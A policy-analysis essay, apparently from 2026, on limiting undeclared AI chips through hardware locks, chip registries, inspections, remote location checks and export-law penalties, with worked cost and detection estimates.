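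Joint signing is not enough if the manufacturer still controls the firmware. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature protects the firmware from changes. A dishonest manufacturer could sign a second version that has no lock, or one that replaces the regulator's key with its own. The regulator would also have to approve every firmware release, or store its key where the manufacturer can't replace it by signing new firmware.

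Petrie later proposed, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), building thousands of independent license-checking blocks into each chip. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the masks used to manufacture the chip fix the blocks' public keys in memory, so a software update can't change them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

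*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the accelerator and a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, with rules that a quorum of states could set. The design would be open source, and all the parties would monitor the supply chain for the processors and enclosures. It is the only one of these proposals meant to satisfy rival governments that don't trust the manufacturer, and it is the most difficult to build.

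### What a lock is worth against out-of-reach buyers

A registry entry makes no difference to a buyer whom nobody inspects. A lock could, because a locked chip is equally useless in every country. Let V be the value of an unlocked undeclared chip to such a buyer, B the one-time cost of defeating the lock, b the extra work on each chip, and n the number of chips. A locked chip is then worth

V − b − B/n

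In the earlier example, an out-of-reach buyer valued an undeclared chip at $57,100. If defeating the lock costs $50 million plus $2,000 a chip (both assumed), a locked chip is worth $50,100 in a batch of 10,000 but only $5,100 in a batch of 1,000, which is less than the plant's assumed cost of $6,250 per chip. If each chip needed $30,000 of delicate work instead of $2,000, its value would fall to $22,100 even in the larger batch. Petrie likewise gives priority to stopping attacks that an adversary could apply cheaply to thousands of chips.

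A lock is more effective against smuggling than against secret production, because a smuggler has to take the chip with the lock in place, whereas a dishonest plant can try to leave it out. If the lock is only in the firmware, the plant needs one unlocked version signed by the designer. If it consists of thousands of blocks in the circuit, the plant needs an altered design and a new set of masks. Even if these cost $50 million, that would be small compared with the $571 million value of a batch of 10,000 chips. The greater obstacle may be finding engineers who can alter the design and are willing to keep quiet about it.

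### Objections to locks

The locks depend on the regulator's private key, and anyone who obtained it could issue unlimited licenses. An employee of the manufacturer could also slip a backdoor into the firmware. Besides joint signing, Petrie recommends that outside researchers attack the design before release and receive rewards for the flaws they report. He would prefer that manufacturers pay these rewards, because they otherwise prioritize low cost and few disruptions for customers.

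Owners may worry more about losing the use of their chips. Petrie and colleagues would keep the mechanism that disables a chip after tampering separate from everything else, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But a regulator can still stop a chip by declining to renew its license. Petrie counts this as a benefit, since regulators could hold back licenses if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. A government whose economy depends on these chips might see this power as a foreign kill switch. Requiring a quorum of states makes abuse harder, and Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the rules a chip could carry. Longer licenses would also reassure owners, but they would let a diverted chip run longer before it stopped.

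Faults could also shut down honest owners' chips. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) designed a lock that depends on a radio check of the chip's location, and they set its limit so that an honest owner's chip fails one check in a thousand. An earlier design erased the chip's key after a single failure, so a chip checked every hour would last about six weeks on average. They replaced erasure with short leases. A chip that fails a check stops when its lease runs out and starts again once it passes. So far they have tested this only in simulation.

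Identity numbers alone have drawn privacy objections before. Intel gave its Pentium III processors a serial number that software could read. In 1999 several privacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and Intel later dropped the feature. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial information and concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through computing hardware. They would exempt small-scale computing, which would exclude personal computers but would not address the objections of data center operators.

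Chips already in use have no new lock or treaty certificate. Petrie suggests that governments could require owners to install the licensing firmware, or make installation a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. Attestation could then show that an owner had installed it. But a plant that still makes an older model could pass off new undeclared chips as old ones. The authority would therefore need to set a deadline for registering existing chips and treat any that are unlisted after it as undeclared. Koushanfar reports that test equipment can identify existing chips, with no added parts, by measuring small differences in their timing or electrical leakage. Those measurements would keep an owner from later swapping a registered chip for an undeclared one.

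### What accelerators support in 2026

Much of what chip identities require already exists. According to a 2024 Nvidia product brief that Petrie quotes, the H100 accepts only authenticated firmware and blocks a return to older versions. Petrie inferred that the chip had the essential features for his licensing design, though he couldn't tell how much secure memory was free. He estimated that a working prototype would take three months and a more robust version six.

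Metering is less advanced. The H100 can already count its own operations, but Ansari notes that the counters are for debugging and are accessible through the firmware, which makes them a weak basis for a lock. He considers on-chip metering, including the embedded blocks and the guarantee processor, plausible but still without working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach users.

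Nvidia also offers an optional service that reports the status of a customer's chips, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator can disable or remove the reporting software. They describe an indictment over more than $300 million of servers, some with H100s, that allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Singapore. The indictment led to an arrest on October 1, 2026. Investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records, without data from the chips.

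## Registering owners and data centers, and checking the entries

An inspector can't tell from a serial number or key alone who owns a chip or where it belongs. Officials have to record both and keep the record current for years as owners resell, move, repair and eventually throw away the chip.

In the simplest version, described by Scher and Thiergart, chip owners or data center operators tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and every sale requires an update with the new owner and location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a similar central list for BIS, with serial numbers, owners and ideally resales abroad. These proposals barely cover repairs and scrapping, though Shavit wanted owners to report damaged chips. The procedure below is a sketch that adds the missing steps, and no government has adopted it.

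| Event | Who files | What changes in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Final test | Manufacturer | New entry with serial number, model, public key and first owner |
| Sale | Seller and buyer, separately | Owner |
| Move | Owner and operator of the receiving site | Location |
| Repair | Owner and repair firm | Status and temporary location |
| Scrapping | Owner, then the official who receives the chip | Officials cancel the identity |

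When the buyer and seller must both report each sale, officials notice if only one does. Buyers could also look up a serial number before paying to see whether the seller is the listed owner, so those who bought undeclared chips would find it hard to claim they didn't know.

Many chips reach their owners through resellers, who are numerous, small and scattered around the world, so many parties would handle the filings. Avellar and Grunewald concluded that BIS could not follow the paper trail of every exported chip, and suggested tracing a random sample from contracts and shipping documents. If the registry rejected any sale by someone other than the listed owner, each sale would add to the paper trail. Foreign resellers would have to take part, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that some foreign governments may not cooperate.

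American law currently gives Nvidia and the server builders little reason to care where their chips end up. They are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip, unless they know that the reseller plans to divert it. BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind", so they can't avoid responsibility by refusing to look. Under a registry, the last listed owner could remain responsible for a chip until someone else registers as its owner.

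The owner's name may also reveal little about who controls the chips, since the owner can be a shell company. For high-risk exports, Avellar and Grunewald want sellers to collect the buyer's registration number, its ultimate owners and their shareholdings, and the address where the chips will run. Commercial software can check these details against sanctions lists and corporate records, but those sources may not include a sophisticated buyer.

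### Identities of dead chips

An owner can report a working chip as scrapped and then sell it off the record. An owner can also fail to report that a chip has died, which leaves a valid identity that someone could attach to an undeclared chip. Both are harder if the owner has to hand in the chip before officials cancel its entry.

The number of identities involved depends on how many chips die. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. At that rate, about 91,000 of them would die each year. If owners failed to report one in ten, about 9,000 identities would stay valid, nearly enough to cover the plant's 10,000 undeclared chips.

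This estimate is rough because a rate of 0.45 percent in a group of 1,056 is about five chips a year, so a few extra failures at one computing center would change it considerably. It is also unclear whether the 20.2 million are physical chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten call them, or H100-equivalents. If they are H100-equivalents and the average chip is as powerful as two H100s, there are 10.1 million chips and about 45,000 failures. If the average chip is weaker than an H100, there are more than 20.2 million chips and more failures than first estimated.

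Besides the chips that fail, owners discard working chips that have become too slow. If they retired 5 percent of the stock this way each year, another million identities would need canceling. A plant could use only the identities that match a model it makes, which rules out most of the oldest. If chips prove their identity with a secret key, a dead chip's serial number is useless without the key. The risk is greatest for older chips that officials enrolled by serial number alone.

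### Registering chips or registering buildings

Governments could register data centers instead of chips, or register both. Scher and Thiergart suggest, as one possible rule, that any data center drawing more than 1 megawatt should register, even if it has no AI chips, because its owner could install some later. A megawatt can power about 1,000 H100s.

Data centers are easier to find than chips and harder to move, and inspectors could use a list of them to decide where to go. But the list would be long and mostly irrelevant. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above this size. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that AI accounted for less than a fifth of the power that data centers use. Some data centers that aren't used for AI run classified government networks, and their owners would object to foreign inspectors.

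The rule would also miss many buyers of undeclared chips. A dozen sites with fewer than 900 chips each could take the plant's whole batch of 10,000 without any of them reaching 1 megawatt. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 1-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of 4,100 H100s after three years.

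Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips over buildings also suits the aim of lowering resale value, because an inspector who finds an accelerator in a registered building still has to know whether it is legal. The building list is useful as a cross-check because, if owners and site operators both report what is in a building, an owner who wants to hide chips there needs the operator's help.

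A chip registry also needs a threshold below which holdings are exempt. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds in earlier proposals. The lowest, 16 H100s, is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre would require licenses above 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, respectively. An H100 performs roughly 10^15, so these limits equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

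All of these limits are meant to catch dangerous AI projects, and a plant could sell its chips in lots that fall below all of them. A registry meant to make undeclared chips harder to sell would therefore need to cover every accelerator, down to a single card. Manufacturers could create the entries automatically, so a small owner would only have to file once at purchase and again at resale or scrapping. Governments could exempt small owners from routine inspections and still make it illegal for them to own an unregistered chip.

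### Enrolling existing chips

Most of the world's accelerators would predate the registry. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions already existed and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally. They proposed that countries declare their AI data centers, identify and count the chips in each, and let inspectors check a random sample. Manufacturers' sales records could help locate the rest.

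Koopmanschap and Barten also expect most existing chips to enter the registry through declarations. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

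If a million old chips were unlisted, the authority would have trouble proving that an unlisted chip came from secret production, because it could be an old one whose owner missed the deadline. The plant would also face competition, because owners of the old chips might sell to the same customers, and they would have 100 times as many chips as the plant's batch. How much this lowers the price depends on how many of those owners want to sell and how old their chips are.

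A late amnesty would bring some of these chips into the registry, but the plant might try to enroll new chips as old ones. To prevent this, officials could require that the serial number of any chip entered late appear in the manufacturer's sales records from before the registry began. This check works if the manufacturer is honest and an independent body received a copy of the records at the start.

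### Inspecting a declared site

Once a site has filed its list, inspectors can compare it with the chips in the racks. Avellar and Grunewald describe how this would work for exported chips. Before the visit, the company sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping records, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors read the serial numbers of a random sample, photograph the equipment, and write a report that lists any discrepancies. Attestation is a stronger check but takes more time, so Avellar and Grunewald would screen with serial numbers and confirm with attestation on running chips.

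A random sample can be quite small. If a share q of a site's chips is undeclared and inspectors check m of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^m

With q = 1 percent and m = 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The size of the site hardly affects this. Checking 300 chips works about as well at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 10,000, even though it covers only 0.3 percent of the larger site. At a site with 1,000 chips, about 260 checks give the same chance.

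Inspectors need more checks when undeclared chips make up a smaller share of a site's total. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they need about 3,000 checks if the share is 0.1 percent, and about 17,000 if 16 undeclared chips are hidden among 100,000. An operator is therefore less likely to be caught if it hides only a few undeclared chips among many legal ones, but it can't absorb much of the plant's output that way. If every site kept its undeclared share to 1 percent, the sites would need about a million legal chips between them to hide 10,000 undeclared ones.

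Inspectors can also count the accelerators at a site. If it has 10,000 registry entries and 10,100 accelerators, a full count finds the extra 100 without anyone reading a serial number. Scher and Thiergart also mention comparing the power a site draws with the power its declared chips should draw. They warn that this is difficult where a site mixes old and new chips or AI and other computing. One percent more chips would add about 1 percent to the power draw, which would be easy to miss.

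We can use these figures to estimate how many inspections would produce the chances of discovery in the earlier price examples. If a visit has a 95 percent chance of finding undeclared chips, inspectors need to visit about 21 percent of sites a year to give each chip a 20 percent chance of discovery. With between 1,325 and 30,000 sites above 1 megawatt, they would need to make 280 to 6,300 visits a year. A 5 percent chance would require 70 to 1,600 visits a year.

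The arithmetic depends on the inspectors choosing chips from the racks, because the registry doesn't list undeclared ones. The inspectors also have to arrive before the operator can move the undeclared chips. With a week's notice, the operator can remove them, and then 300 checks will find none.

An inspection can go wrong even when inspectors see the equipment. According to Avellar and Grunewald, American prosecutors in 2026 charged three men affiliated with Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Before inspectors came to check on the servers, the men had allegedly shipped them out and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare visitors' credentials with those the company sent in advance,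 examine labels for tampering, and test whether the machines work.

The alleged scheme hid missing chips, whereas an owner of undeclared chips has to hide extra ones. The owner needs only to keep inspectors out of a room or give the extra chips serial numbers that pass a registry lookup. Testing whether a machine works does not expose the extra chips, because they work normally. Attestation does, provided the plant that made them could not get certificates for them.

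### Checks from a distance

Visits are expensive, and BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not close the gap. Avellar and Grunewald therefore considered several remote checks and rated how reliably each would detect violations by states, companies using intermediaries, and smuggling brokers. The ratings are their judgment, not test results. The last column is an inference from how each check works.

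| Check | Effectiveness | Access required | Could it find a chip with no entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Not invasive | Rarely |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes, if inspectors choose from the racks |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Sometimes |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Yes, if the auditor chooses the racks |
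| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Signal-delay check | High | Not invasive | No |

BIS would make random return requests by picking serial numbers from the registry and giving each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. An owner who has sent the chip to a forbidden country would struggle to get it back in time. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centers already swap out broken chips, and BIS could lend a replacement. The offices would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Under a treaty, an international body would presumably need its own offices, since few governments would want to send their chips to an American embassy.

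Signal-delay checks measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers from the server. The chip has to answer by attestation, so another computer can't reply for it.

Avellar and Grunewald give prices only for these checks, estimating less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. If one network could serve all 20.2 million chips, even the higher server cost would be about 62 cents a chip per year. Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought such checks were two to four years away and doubted that the keys on existing chips were secure enough against a determined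 state. Avellar and Grunewald, who are mostly concerned with export controls, expect to have the checks working in about a year. They acknowledge that a cheat could manipulate the delays or take over one of the servers, and that the checks can't locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse.

Two of the three highest-rated checks would miss an undeclared chip with no registry entry, because nobody can request its return or notice that it has failed to answer a signal. Avellar and Grunewald designed the checks for exported chips that someone has diverted, so this isn't a flaw in the ratings. The checks would still help against an undeclared chip that uses a dead chip's identity. Its owner might have to send it to a laboratory, where technicians could find that it lacks the right key. If two chips had the same key, signal-delay checks could reveal that one identity was answering from two distant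 places.

### Sites that nobody declared

Even careful sampling covers only the sites inspectors know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on declared nuclear facilities, which, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to assess each country as a whole, using a wider range of information.

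Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a hidden data center must be for outsiders to have little chance of noticing it. The main clue is cooling, since the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of detection if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Good |
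| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-meter container | Very low |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only about 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers next to a small building is suspicious. Smaller sites lack this sign, and electricity records don't help identify them either, because a 100-kilowatt load is typical of a mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

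The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which a program searching satellite images found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better. But the limit depends on nobody trying to hide a data center. If someone is, they say that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Newer chips also need less power for the same work, so more and more computing fits below 10 megawatts.

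A building that held all 10,000 undeclared chips would be at the edge of what satellites can detect. Ten buyers with 1,000 chips each would probably escape notice, and 625 buyers with 16 each almost certainly would. For these smaller buyers, the annual chance of discovery may be far below the 5 percent in the earlier example. At 1 percent, with a $50,000 fine, a buyer would value an undeclared chip at about $54,100, compared with $57,100 for a buyer with no fear of discovery. The fine would have to be nearly $1.8 million to make the chip worthless. A buyer with a small hidden site in a member state would therefore pay almost as much as a buyer abroad.

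Most of the remaining ways to find such sites depend on people and paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten list whistleblowers, sales records, building permits and human intelligence, but they note that small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Epoch AI matched 78 percent of the world's frontier chips to an owner but located facilities housing only 15 percent. It searched only for large sites, and a broader search would find more.

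Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as smaller amounts of computing come to matter. They add that this search mostly ends once existing chips are registered, provided inspectors track every new chip from the plant to a monitored data center. A plant that secretly exceeds its quota breaks that condition, and inspectors must search again for each new undeclared batch. This is a strong reason to fund inspections of the few plants before inspections of the many possible buyers.

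### American law in December 2026

No American law creates a general chip registry, but some existing rules require parts of one. Data Center Validated End Users, which are foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips, must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require such logs from other owners. BIS has export licenses and shipping records, but these show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now. Chip plants must also send BIS quarterly reports about certain companies whose designs they make.

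The Chip Security Act would go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute the autumn's push for stricter export controls to a scandal at Nvidia involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On December 4, Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard, citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

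According to Eastland, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the committee's March version, which gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could move the evidence before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, though the department could still make its audits unannounced.

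Even with surprise audits, the act would fall well short of a registry. It covers only chips sent abroad, so owners of chips inside the United States would not have to register them. The department could comply by requiring audits or signal checks without keeping a central list of owners. The reported text also has no provision for comparing the number of chips in use with the number that plants have made, which is how a registry would expose secret production.

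The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. A few days before Eastland's report, however, the company announced that it would require neoclouds (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it doesn't show that tracking would withstand a determined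 smuggler. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip could connect.

A more serious objection is that buyers may switch to suppliers outside the rules. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a congressman who voted to restrict satellite exports in 1998 recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears the same for AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. American export controls have limited which chips Chinese customers can buy, so those sales don't show that tracking requirements drive customers away. The objection would also be much weaker under a global production cap, because Huawei's chips would need registry entries too. If China stayed out,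 though, customers who disliked the registry could buy from Huawei, and inspectors in member states would have to decide how to treat an accelerator that was legal where it was made.

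## Penalties for buying, hosting or renting undeclared chips

In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law, even if they had bought the chips openly. The warning relied on General Prohibition 10, which penalizes people for dealing in an item after someone else has broken the law to make or ship it. A rule against undeclared chips would have to work the same way, because most buyers would have no part in making them.

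### General Prohibition 10

BIS's *Part 764*, the chapter of the export regulations on violations and sanctions, restates the prohibition. Nobody may order, buy, store, use, sell, lend, transport, finance or service an item while knowing that a violation connected with it has occurred or will occur. A similar list for undeclared chips would cover the buyer, the reseller, the data center that hosts the chips, the cloud firm that rents them out, and the bank that lends the money. Customers who buy computing time are a harder case, because their software runs on the chips but they never hold them.

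Foreign resellers are liable too. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can fine them on its own authority, but arresting them requires an indictment and extradition.

The prohibition applies only to people with "knowledge" of the violation. According to Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, this includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, so a buyer need not be certain. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, writes that BIS used to apply the prohibition mostly to companies that had reported their own illegal exports. Those companies had to stop dealing with the goods until BIS gave permission.

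After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS began publishing a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in violation of American export controls. The list notified the whole industry of the apparent violations at once, so anyone who serviced a listed plane could no longer claim ignorance. It grew to hundreds of aircraft, and BIS claimed that cutting off service had effectively stopped their international flights from Russia.

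BIS could list those planes because it knew which ones they were. No authority could list undeclared chips, because it wouldn't know their serial numbers. A registry solves this by listing the legal chips, so buyers can treat a missing entry as a warning.

### The Ascend guidance

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed them with American software or technology, or that a plant had made them with equipment derived from it. If so, the law required one license to send the design to the plant and another to send the finished chips back, and producing the chips without those licenses was illegal.

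BIS therefore presumed that the prohibition applied to all three, and warned that other advanced Chinese chips carried the same risk. It told companies to confirm with their supplier that both licenses existed before buying or using such a chip. The only exception was for people who obtain a chip solely to test it. According to Lichtenbaum, a company that can't show that BIS authorized a chip's production may be liable for using it. A registry would make authorization much easier to confirm, because the buyer could look up a serial number instead of asking Huawei for its paperwork.

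BIS officials later told industry groups that they read the prohibition broadly enough to cover a company that supplies a part for someone else's Ascend server or updates software supporting the chip's use. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for this unclear, since a company supplying a part is arguably not using or servicing the chip. A treaty could avoid this dispute by listing the services it forbids.

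The guidance also ran into political trouble. The Commerce Department first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate export controls, but it soon dropped the phrase and referred to "risks" instead, The Japan Times reported. On May 21, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce the restrictions might break Chinese law, including its law against foreign sanctions (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). A company with business in both countries could face an American penalty for using the chips and a Chinese one for refusing them. If China stayed out of a registry, buyers might face the same conflict.

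It is unclear whether BIS has ever punished a company for using an Ascend chip. Huawei's shipments in China nearly doubled in the year after the warning, but that is weak evidence of how companies elsewhere reacted, because many of its customers there have little to fear from BIS and few legal alternatives.

### Knowledge, a duty to check, or strict liability

Lawmakers could punish only people who knew that a chip was undeclared, require everyone to check the registry and punish those who didn't, or impose strict liability, which applies regardless of what a person knew or did to find out. In American export law, criminal penalties require willful conduct and General Prohibition 10 requires knowledge, but the general ban on prohibited conduct mentions no state of mind. The table shows how each standard might apply to undeclared chips.

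| Party | Liable only if it knew | Duty to check | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Can blame the seller unless messages or a very low price suggest otherwise | Looks up every chip before paying | Pays even if a forgery was convincing |
| Reseller | Has the same excuse, but a professional is less believable | Looks up every chip and reports the sale | Demands guarantees from its own supplier |
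| Hosting data center | Rarely liable, because customers bring their own machines | Checks machines when they arrive | Has to open customers' machines or turn customers away |
| Cloud firm | Liable if its purchasing staff knew | Checks chips before renting them out | Pays for its suppliers' fraud |
| Customer renting computing time | Almost never liable | Asks the cloud firm for proof of attestation | Liable for hardware it has never seen |

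An undeclared chip is worth more to a buyer if the fine applies only to buyers who knew it was undeclared. In the earlier example, a buyer facing a 20 percent yearly chance of discovery and a $50,000 fine would pay at most $10,600. If prosecutors had to prove knowledge and could do so in one case out of five (an assumed figure), the expected fine after discovery would fall to $10,000, and the most the buyer would pay would rise to about $29,800.

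A quick registry lookup removes most of this difference. If the registry logs each query, an honest buyer can prove that it checked. Prosecutors no longer need to find out what a buyer was thinking, because one who saw "no entry" and paid anyway knew the chip was undeclared, and one who never looked broke the duty to check.

American regulators already use a similar presumption. Under a BIS rule of November 2026, a company that supplies chips to a foreign data center must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

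A registry lookup won't expose a copied serial number if the seller also poses as the listed owner. It would be reasonable to require large buyers to run an attestation check as well, while letting someone buying a single card rely on the lookup. Once buyers have this duty, strict liability would mostly add penalties for those deceived by a good forgery. It could also discourage data centers from reporting undeclared chips they find, since they would be fined for hosting them. For customers who rent computing time, liability for knowing violations is probably enough until cloud firms can routinely pass on proof of attestation.

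### Innocent purchasers

A buyer may do every required check and later learn that the chip's identity was forged. Fining that buyer would achieve little, but letting the buyer keep the chip would weaken the production cap and raise the price of undeclared chips. In the example, if prosecutors can prove knowledge in one case out of five, and all other owners avoid the fine and keep their chips, the most a buyer would pay rises from $29,800 to about $45,800.

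The authority could therefore confiscate the chip, waive the fine and leave the buyer to recover the money from the seller. Buyers would then prefer sellers who are likely to still be in business in a few years, and a middleman for a secret plant is unlikely to be. If the authority compensated buyers in full, they would have little reason to do more than the minimum checks, and a well-forged chip could sell for almost as much as a declared one.

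American export rules are more lenient in some cases. A person who learns that an item was involved in a violation can notify BIS and ask permission to keep using it. BIS also made a special rule for goods that had reached Libya illegally before the United States ended its embargo in April 2004. People could use and service the less sensitive goods without a license if, within 90 days of first using or servicing them, they reported what they knew about how the goods had arrived. More sensitive goods required a license, and the rule excluded anyone who had taken part in the original illegal export.

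Similar reports about undeclared chips could lead investigators to the plant that made them. If the authority let an owner keep a chip in return for cooperating, it could subtract that chip from the plant's next quota to keep total production within the cap over time.

### Fines and the loss of future supply

A cloud firm that uses undeclared chips could lose the chips, pay a fine for each, or lose its license to operate if governments required one. It could also lose access to new declared chips, vendor support or loans. American law already provides for several of these penalties. BIS can impose civil fines and deny a company export privileges, which can cut it off from American goods. Courts can punish willful violations with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A convicted person also forfeits the exported items, the proceeds and any property used in the crime, according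 to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile.

A large cloud firm could lose far more from a ban on buying new chips than from a fine. Suppose the firm buys 50,000 declared chips a year and gains about $32,000 on each, as in the earlier example of a buyer who pays $31,250 for a chip worth $63,400. A one-year ban would cost it $1.6 billion. A fine of $50,000 for each of 1,000 undeclared chips would cost it $50 million.

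With a 5 percent chance of discovery, the ban has an expected cost of $80 million. The 1,000 undeclared chips would be worth at most $57 million if nobody ever found them, so the firm should turn them down even if the plant offers them for free.

The threat of a ban on buying new chips is weaker when declared chips are scarce. At a price of $63,400, the firm in the example loses nothing when a government stops it from buying a new chip. A real cloud firm would still lose money because it would have empty buildings and customers it couldn't serve, but it would lose less than $1.6 billion.

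Banning a firm from buying declared chips can also make it a customer for the secret plant. In the earlier example, if there were no further fine, a buyer who can't get declared chips would pay up to $34,600 for an undeclared one instead of less than $2,500. Governments would therefore have to inspect banned firms more often and keep another penalty in reserve.

Withdrawing vendor support has a similar effect if the vendor stops servicing all of a firm's chips, including the legal ones. Lenders can add pressure too. After the November rule, Katten advised them to check borrowers' compliance with export controls and to broaden the conditions that put a loan in default. If loan contracts also treated having undeclared chips as a default, a few such chips could make the debt on an entire data center due immediately.

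Losing its operating license would stop a firm from earning money on the chips it already has, so the threat remains serious even when new chips are scarce. But a government may hesitate to shut down a company whose services its own agencies use. Fines are a more credible threat, and governments can scale them to the number of chips involved.

### Firms with little to lose

These threats do little to deter a company set up to run 16 undeclared chips for three years. It plans no further purchases, borrows nothing and has never had vendor support. If fined, it can go bankrupt, and its owners can start another company.

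A firm loses its investment if the government confiscates its undeclared chips, and its managers may fear prison. Governments could also require a deposit from anyone who operates accelerators, though a firm that hides its chips won't pay one.

Penalizing the hosting data center may work better when a small firm rents space in someone else's building. The host usually plans to stay in business, and it earns much less from each chip than the owner does. In the earlier example, with a 5 percent yearly chance of discovery, a fine had to reach $342,000 per chip to deter an owner earning $18,000 a year. Assuming the host makes $3,000 a year in profit on the same chip, a fine of $57,000 is enough. Fining hosts would not deter a firm that runs its chips in its own warehouse.

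### Do buyers respond, or do they rent?

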